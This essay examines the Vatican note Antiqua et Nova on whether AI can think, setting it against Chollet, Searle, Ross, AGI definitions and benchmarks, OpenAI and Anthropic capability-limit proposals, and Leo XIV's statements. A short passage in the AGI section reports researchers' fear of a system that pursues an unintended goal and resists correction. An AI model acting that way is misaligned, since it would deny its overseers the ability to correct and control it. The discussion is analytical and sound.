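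Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional". They don't care whether a machine with a high score uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large lookup table. Understanding, consciousness and the soul matter to them only if these measurably affect performance, though they add that they aren't denying such things exist. The drafters describe almost exactly this attitude. But Legg and Hutter built their definition from ten that psychologists had given for human intelligence, including the ability "to solve new problems" and the ability to adapt to an environment. Psychologists had been defining human intelligence functionally for decades, so paragraph 10 draws too sharp a contrast between a human faculty and a functional notion peculiar to AI.

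In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, rejects skill at tasks as the measure of intelligence because developers can "buy" almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He argues that a person who plays chess well must have learned it with a general ability that would be useful elsewhere, whereas a chess program need not have any such ability. People who call the program intelligent mistake its makers' intelligence for its own. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and has experienced. He also cites a paraphrase of McCarthy, whom the drafters credit with a behavioural definition. In this paraphrase, AI is about machines doing tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand".

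Paragraph 29, which denies that intelligence is merely the ability to perform specific tasks, repeats a point that Chollet, a leading AI researcher, had made just over five years earlier. The drafters could fairly answer that Chollet still measures behaviour, only over a longer period. Not everyone in computing accepts his definition as complete, either. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), Yuri Gurevich doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though he grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

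In ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Chollet and colleagues describe a test based on his definition of intelligence. It consists of small puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. The games use no words or cultural symbols, and the score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people meeting the same game for the first time. A model's private reasoning doesn't count as a move. In March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent.

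Low scores on such tests may not last. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that competition entries on Chollet's first version, from 2019, rose from about 20 per cent in 2020 to 53.5 per cent in 2024. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, warns that such tests may measure a knack for one kind of puzzle. The drafters did not base their argument on test scores, so scores can neither refute nor confirm it.

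### From "defined functionally" to "cannot think"

*Antiqua et Nova* needs a further premise about what thinking is to conclude that AI systems do not think. AI researchers may judge systems only by their responses, but this tells us about the researchers' method, not whether the systems think. Similarly, if an examiner marks answers without seeing how the candidates reached them, it doesn't follow that the candidates didn't think.

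*Antiqua et Nova* comes close to a different argument in paragraph 32, where it describes AI's abilities as "only a fraction" of the human mind's. But having a fraction of the mind's intelligence would still mean having some intelligence. A paragraph later, it calls AI's capacities "incomparable" with the human ability to grasp reality, but the comparison it has just made weakens that point.

The argument depends on a premise in footnote 12, that human thought by its nature "eludes programming and transcends constraints". This could mean that nobody can write out rules for thinking, but machine learning doesn't require anyone to. Or it could mean that no computation could amount to thought. That would support the conclusion, but it is also most of what Antiqua et Nova sets out to show, and the note gives it only one sentence. One possible argument for it uses Gödel's theorem, that any consistent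 formal system rich enough for arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a human mind can see the truth of such a statement where a machine cannot. Turing had already objected that nobody has proved the human intellect free of similar limits.

Antiqua et Nova also argues, in paragraph 31, that AI cannot develop as people do, through sensation, emotion and company, because it lacks a physical body. This is true of a chatbot, but a robot that learned by moving about and dealing with people would have a body of some kind. The note would then have to explain why it was the wrong kind. Its account of body and soul as one nature could supply a reason, but only for readers who accept that account.

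Antiqua et Nova is also inconsistent about whether AI's limits are permanent. Paragraph 32 says AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment or the ability to form authentic relationships. Other paragraphs omit "currently": only a human being is truly a moral agent (39), no AI application can genuinely feel empathy (61), and AI can only simulate relationships (63). Footnote 10 extends the denial to future AGI. The statements about morality could be compatible if a machine might someday give sound moral advice without being responsible for anything. The statements about relationships are harder to reconcile, because a simulated relationship is never an authentic one. "Currently" is a mistake if the limits follow from what a machine is, but the unqualified denials go too far if the limits follow from what today's machines can do.

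### The strongest replies

Defenders of machine thought can start from how people recognise thought in one another. Michael Dummett, an Oxford philosopher and a Catholic, wrote in a passage Block quotes that a robot might behave in all the ways essential to a speaker of a language, and that people could then attribute an implicit grasp of meaning to it "with as much right as to a human speaker". David Chalmers, in a 1995 paper on consciousness, imagined surgeons replacing a person's brain cells one by one with chips that do the same job, while the person goes on talking and behaving as before. It is hard to believe that the person's experience fades while they sincerely report that nothing has changed. This is a good argument that the material doesn't matter, but it applies to a machine organised like a brain, and a language model is not organised that way.

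The best-known argument on the drafters' side comes from John Searle, an American philosopher, not a theologian. In 1980 he imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols. The man's written answers satisfy Chinese speakers outside, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Legg and Hutter answer that if understanding makes no difference to performance, it is of no practical concern to them. That reply does not address the drafters' concern with what a person is as well as what a person can do. The usual philosophical reply is stronger. It holds that the man is only one part of the system, and perhaps the whole system understands.

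Noreen Herzfeld, a theologian and computer scientist who co-edited the research group's book that the note draws on, bases her argument on relationships instead. In *The Artifice of Intelligence* (2023), she adopts the Protestant theologian Karl Barth's idea that a real encounter requires people to meet eye to eye, speak and listen, help each other, and do all this gladly. A machine might manage some of this, but without a body and feelings it cannot do anything gladly. Her argument fits paragraphs 18 to 20 and 61 of the note well. It shows that machines lack something as companions, but perhaps not that their reasoning is deficient.

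The note doesn't use the argument that would help it most, which the Catholic philosopher James Ross made in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992). Ross argued that no purely physical process can be a case of adding, for example. A calculator does only so many sums before it wears out, so its whole history fits both addition and a rule that matches addition up to the largest sum it ever did and gives 5 for everything beyond. Only its makers' intentions settle which rule it was following. Ross claimed that a person who adds does grasp addition itself, so human thought cannot be wholly physical and a machine cannot share in it. The example of the deviant rule comes from Saul Kripke, who thought it just as troubling for people, since nothing in a person's past sums or mental images seems to fix the rule either. If Kripke is right, Ross loses his contrast between the person and the calculator,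 but otherwise his argument gives footnote 12 the support it lacks, and no improvement in performance would make a machine think.

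## What does the note say about artificial general intelligence, and how has it held up?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the hardest case for the note's view that machines cannot think, because an AGI would do everything that people normally take as a sign of thinking. Antiqua et Nova has no separate section on AGI, but discusses it in a paragraph and two footnotes near the start. Passages on war and worship near the end return to AGI or the dangers people associate with it.

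### The scattered remarks

Antiqua et Nova takes no position in paragraph 9 on whether researchers will achieve AGI. In footnote 9, it objects to transhumanism and posthumanism because the body, in its view, belongs to a person's identity and shares in human dignity, so leaving it behind would be a loss even if the plans worked. This objection does not apply to everyone who wants AGI, since a researcher can want it in order to find new drugs and have no wish to escape the body.

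Antiqua et Nova raises existential risk in paragraph 101, straight after autonomous weapons. It argues that machines that kill with precision are a small step from machines capable of large-scale destruction. It reports that some AI researchers therefore fear for the survival of "entire regions or even of humanity itself", and says this danger "demands serious attention". Paragraph 102 calls the misuse of AI by people with malicious intentions the "more immediate and pressing concern", because AI, like any tool, extends human power, and people have abused power throughout history.

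That ranking was defensible as a judgement of urgency in January 2025, but it is odd to raise the risk of extinction through a discussion of weapons. Researchers who worry about extinction mostly fear a system that pursues a goal its makers never intended and resists correction, which could happen even if no army had armed it. The drafters come closer to this fear in paragraph 45, where they warn that people's ability to control AI "may effectively diminish" as models get better at learning independently. They don't connect the two passages, which would have required them to qualify their comparison of AI with a tool, since a tool like a hammer doesn't become harder to control as it improves.

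Paragraph 104 of Antiqua et Nova describes the optimism about AGI among "some circles of scientists and futurists", then immediately turns to people who look to AI for meaning or fulfilment. Paragraph 105 calls it idolatry to substitute something people have made for God. It says AI may be more seductive than the idols of the Psalms, which have mouths but do not speak, because AI can speak or at least seems to. It adds that people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity. The note never calls AGI researchers idolaters, but the order of its sentences makes it easy for readers to connect AGI research with idolatry, even though expecting a machine to be very capable is different from worshipping it.

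*Antiqua et Nova* gives no date or probability for AGI. It calls AGI "hypothetical" but never says it is impossible, and it doesn't ask anyone to stop trying to build it. Following Pope Francis, it does support a ban on the use of lethal autonomous weapons (paragraph 100).

### A verdict that no test could change

Antiqua et Nova makes its most important statement about AGI in the second sentence of footnote 10, which says that a future AGI might "appear truly intelligent" but "would still remain functional in nature". Suppose that a system learns an unfamiliar trade, proves a theorem that had defeated everyone, and consoles a widow so well that she feels understood. Antiqua et Nova can attribute all of this to appearance, and no test result would change its verdict.

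The strength of the footnote's claim depends on what "functional" means. Paragraph 9 defines AGI by the tasks it can perform. The footnote may mean only that a system meeting this definition has shown it can perform tasks, which is true but leaves open whether the system also thinks. Or it may mean that no such system could think, which is a large claim about machines that the word "functional" doesn't support. In paragraph 10 the word describes how AI researchers understand intelligence, but in the footnote it describes the machine itself.

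A defender would say that human and machine intelligence differ in kind, so better performance cannot close the gap. A forged banknote that fools every detector is still a forgery, because a banknote is genuine only if the right authority issued it. On this view, intelligence belongs to a living person who is open to truth, and a machine that produces the same answers has a different origin and nature. The defender can also argue that this is consistent with paragraph 34, where Antiqua et Nova insists that an unconscious patient, who would score zero on any test, loses none of a person's dignity. Since that dignity does not depend on test results, it seems reasonable that a machine could not gain it by passing tests.

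A critic would ask what could show the drafters to be wrong. We can check a banknote by finding out whether the central bank printed it, but nobody has described a corresponding check for a machine, apart from confirming that it is a machine. The appeal to the patient doesn't help much either, because it concerns worth, and a person who isn't thinking at all can still have full human dignity.

The critic is right that no possible observation could contradict footnote 10. That doesn't make the footnote false or meaningless, and functionalists have a similar problem, since no test score could prove that the right causal organisation is enough for thought. But it does mean the footnote is no reassurance about what AGI would do. A machine with only functional intelligence could still take someone's job, run a fraud or design a virus, because these are all tasks.

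### What would count as AGI?

Under the definition in paragraph 9, a single system would have to perform "any task within the scope of human intelligence", which no human being can do. A leading heart surgeon, for example, probably can't read Hittite or tune a piano. A system that met this standard would surpass every individual person, so the definition blurs the line between AGI and superintelligence even without the looser wording of paragraph 104.

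OpenAI's *Charter* (2018) instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This requires less breadth, since "most" work is enough, but more skill, because the systems must do better than people. It also includes only work with economic value, which leaves out sitting with a dying friend unless somebody pays for it. OpenAI's definition would have illustrated the drafters' worry about valuing people by their work much better than the Turing test does.

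*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The comparison is with one educated person, not the combined skills of all educated people, and it leaves out physical abilities such as movement and touch. The paper rejects economic definitions, pointing out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

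They turn this into a number using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from over a century of test results. They take ten broad abilities from it, give each a maximum of 10 points, and divide each into narrower skills with tasks to test them. One task is to say whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, and another is to list as many uses of a pencil as possible. There is no fixed set of questions that a company could train its model to answer. People do the grading, so two graders may give the same system different scores.

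| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

A third of the 30-point gain came from seeing and hearing, which GPT-4 could not do at all in these tests. Both models scored zero for storing new memories. Developers work around this by giving a model a very long text to reread each time, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such workarounds hide the weakness and will not scale to jobs that take days or weeks. They also warn against relying on the total score, because a system could score 90 with no long-term memory, a condition they compare to amnesia.

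Hendrycks and colleagues count cognitive empathy as part of common sense, and recognising emotion in a face as part of describing images. Antiqua et Nova says in paragraph 61 that emotions cannot be reduced to facial expressions or generated phrases, and that true empathy means welcoming another person as someone unique. A system could therefore score 100 by Hendrycks and colleagues' method without having the kind of empathy the note says AI lacks. Better tests won't settle this disagreement, because it is about what "empathy" means.

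Psychologists have their own concept of general intelligence, *g*, based on the finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued about generality largely without using this work. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception, but they admit that their equal weights are a choice, and different weights would give different totals.

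### Is AI still "narrow"?

In paragraphs 8 and 9, *Antiqua et Nova* divides AI into narrow AI and AGI, with no category in between. One of its examples of narrow AI, predicting the path of a storm, still fits. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the US National Hurricane Center ranks a specialised Google DeepMind model among its best tools.

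The label doesn't fit the models behind today's chatbots. GPT-5 already scored in nine of the ten abilities in the table. AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that an engineer used a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. In March 2026 the best systems scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. By November GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had scored 70.3 per cent on the test's standard set-up, a figure Zvi Mowshowitz quotes from the organisers in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

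These models are not AGI by the standard of paragraph 9 either, because a single failure at something people can do disqualifies them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one that neither had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2 per cent. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method and still did not fully solve the task.

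A scheme called "Levels of AGI", which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also describes, would have served the drafters better than two categories. It separates depth (how well a system performs) from breadth (how many kinds of task it covers). A storm-forecasting system is deep and narrow, while a chatbot is broad and its depth varies greatly from task to task. The drafters left some room for such broad systems in January 2025 by writing that narrow systems are "typically" built for limited functions, but general-purpose models no longer fit even that qualified description.

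The companies that build these models don't agree on how to measure them. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the suggested yardstick was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. One calculates it from the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next:

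perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had guessed among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Four days later, Jared Kaplan of the rival company Anthropic published its own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that a limit based on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which could make a model better at getting things done without making it better at predicting text.

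Both sides are looking for a measure of capability, regardless of whether the models think. Antiqua et Nova describes this functional attitude in paragraph 10, but it is a sensible one for people deciding when a machine has become too powerful to build safely. The dispute also exposes a weakness in the note's definition of superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intellectual capacities, because nobody could enforce a limit on superintelligence without first agreeing which capacities to measure and how.

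### What Leo XIV has kept and left out

Some researchers have tried to interest the Vatican in AGI directly. Religion News Service (2025) reported on a roundtable there that September at which speakers warned of its dangers. The participants included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and the physicist Max Tegmark, who said, "We really need moral leadership on this issue". *A Definition of AGI*, published a month later, lists both men as co-authors. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican on AI, coordinated an appeal to Leo XIV from the same gathering. In Transformer's *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, he calls for binding international treaties and for red lines with independent oversight, and he puts human flourishing above "mere task performance".

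The Verge's *The race to AGI-pill the pope* describes how John-Clark Levin, a researcher at Ray Kurzweil's laboratory, assembled about three dozen academics, scientists, policy researchers and priests to get the Vatican to think harder about AI's more extreme possibilities. Levin told The Verge that he wanted the Church to accept AGI as possible and plausibly coming soon, and to study the implications before scientists were certain. He proposed a formal consultation of experts from around the world, probably under one of the Vatican's two academies for the natural and social sciences. The request is modest, and nothing in Antiqua et Nova rules it out, since footnote 10 concerns what an AGI would be and Levin is asking what would happen if one arrived.

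*Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical of May 2026, must have disappointed him. Field (2026), in *The Pope isn't AGI-pilled*, notes that it doesn't mention superintelligent AI, though she thinks there are good reasons for the omission. Leo XIV opens the encyclical with a choice between building a new Tower of Babel and building a city where God and humanity live together, and that choice doesn't depend on how capable machines become. The encyclical has more authority than the note, but it has no counterpart to the drafters' definition of superintelligence.

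Leo agrees with Antiqua et Nova about the nature of AI but explains his reasons differently. In paragraph 99 he writes that "so-called" artificial intelligences have no experiences and no body, do not feel joy or pain, and do not mature through relationships. He adds that they do not know from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. Most of this is already in paragraphs 31 to 33 and 61 of Antiqua et Nova, but Leo's list is clearer than the phrase "functional in nature" because it names what AI lacks. A critic can dispute each item on the list but would find much less to dispute in the Antiqua et Nova footnote.

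Leo quoted that passage on 30 October 2026 in a speech to AI scientists, at a meeting that the Pontifical Academy for Life organised with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, those present included Tegmark, who chairs the institute, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, said that machines are "tools, not persons", which repeats paragraph 59 of Antiqua et Nova almost word for word. He then opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, because this could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people facing "a faceless entity". That argument is about accountability, and it would still largely hold even if some machines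 turned out to think.

None of Leo's five considerations is about AGI or superintelligence as such. He came nearest when he said that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. Paragraph 102 of Antiqua et Nova puts the misuse of AI by malicious people first. Leo's remark goes further, because a system can be beyond control without anyone meaning harm. He also said that people must sometimes reject applications of AI, and he called for shared standards and independent supervision, but he did not ask for a halt to AGI research.

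A month earlier, Leo XIV (2026) had been more conventional when he addressed one of the academies that Levin had in mind for his consultation. In *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences*, he warned of surveillance, manipulation, discrimination, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, and of the energy and water that "current AI systems" consume. The October meeting brought the Vatican closer to the people who worry about AGI, but its subject was the future of AI in general, which was broader than what Levin had asked for. Even so, in Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI*, Tegmark credits the Vatican with the leadership he had asked for thirteen months earlier.
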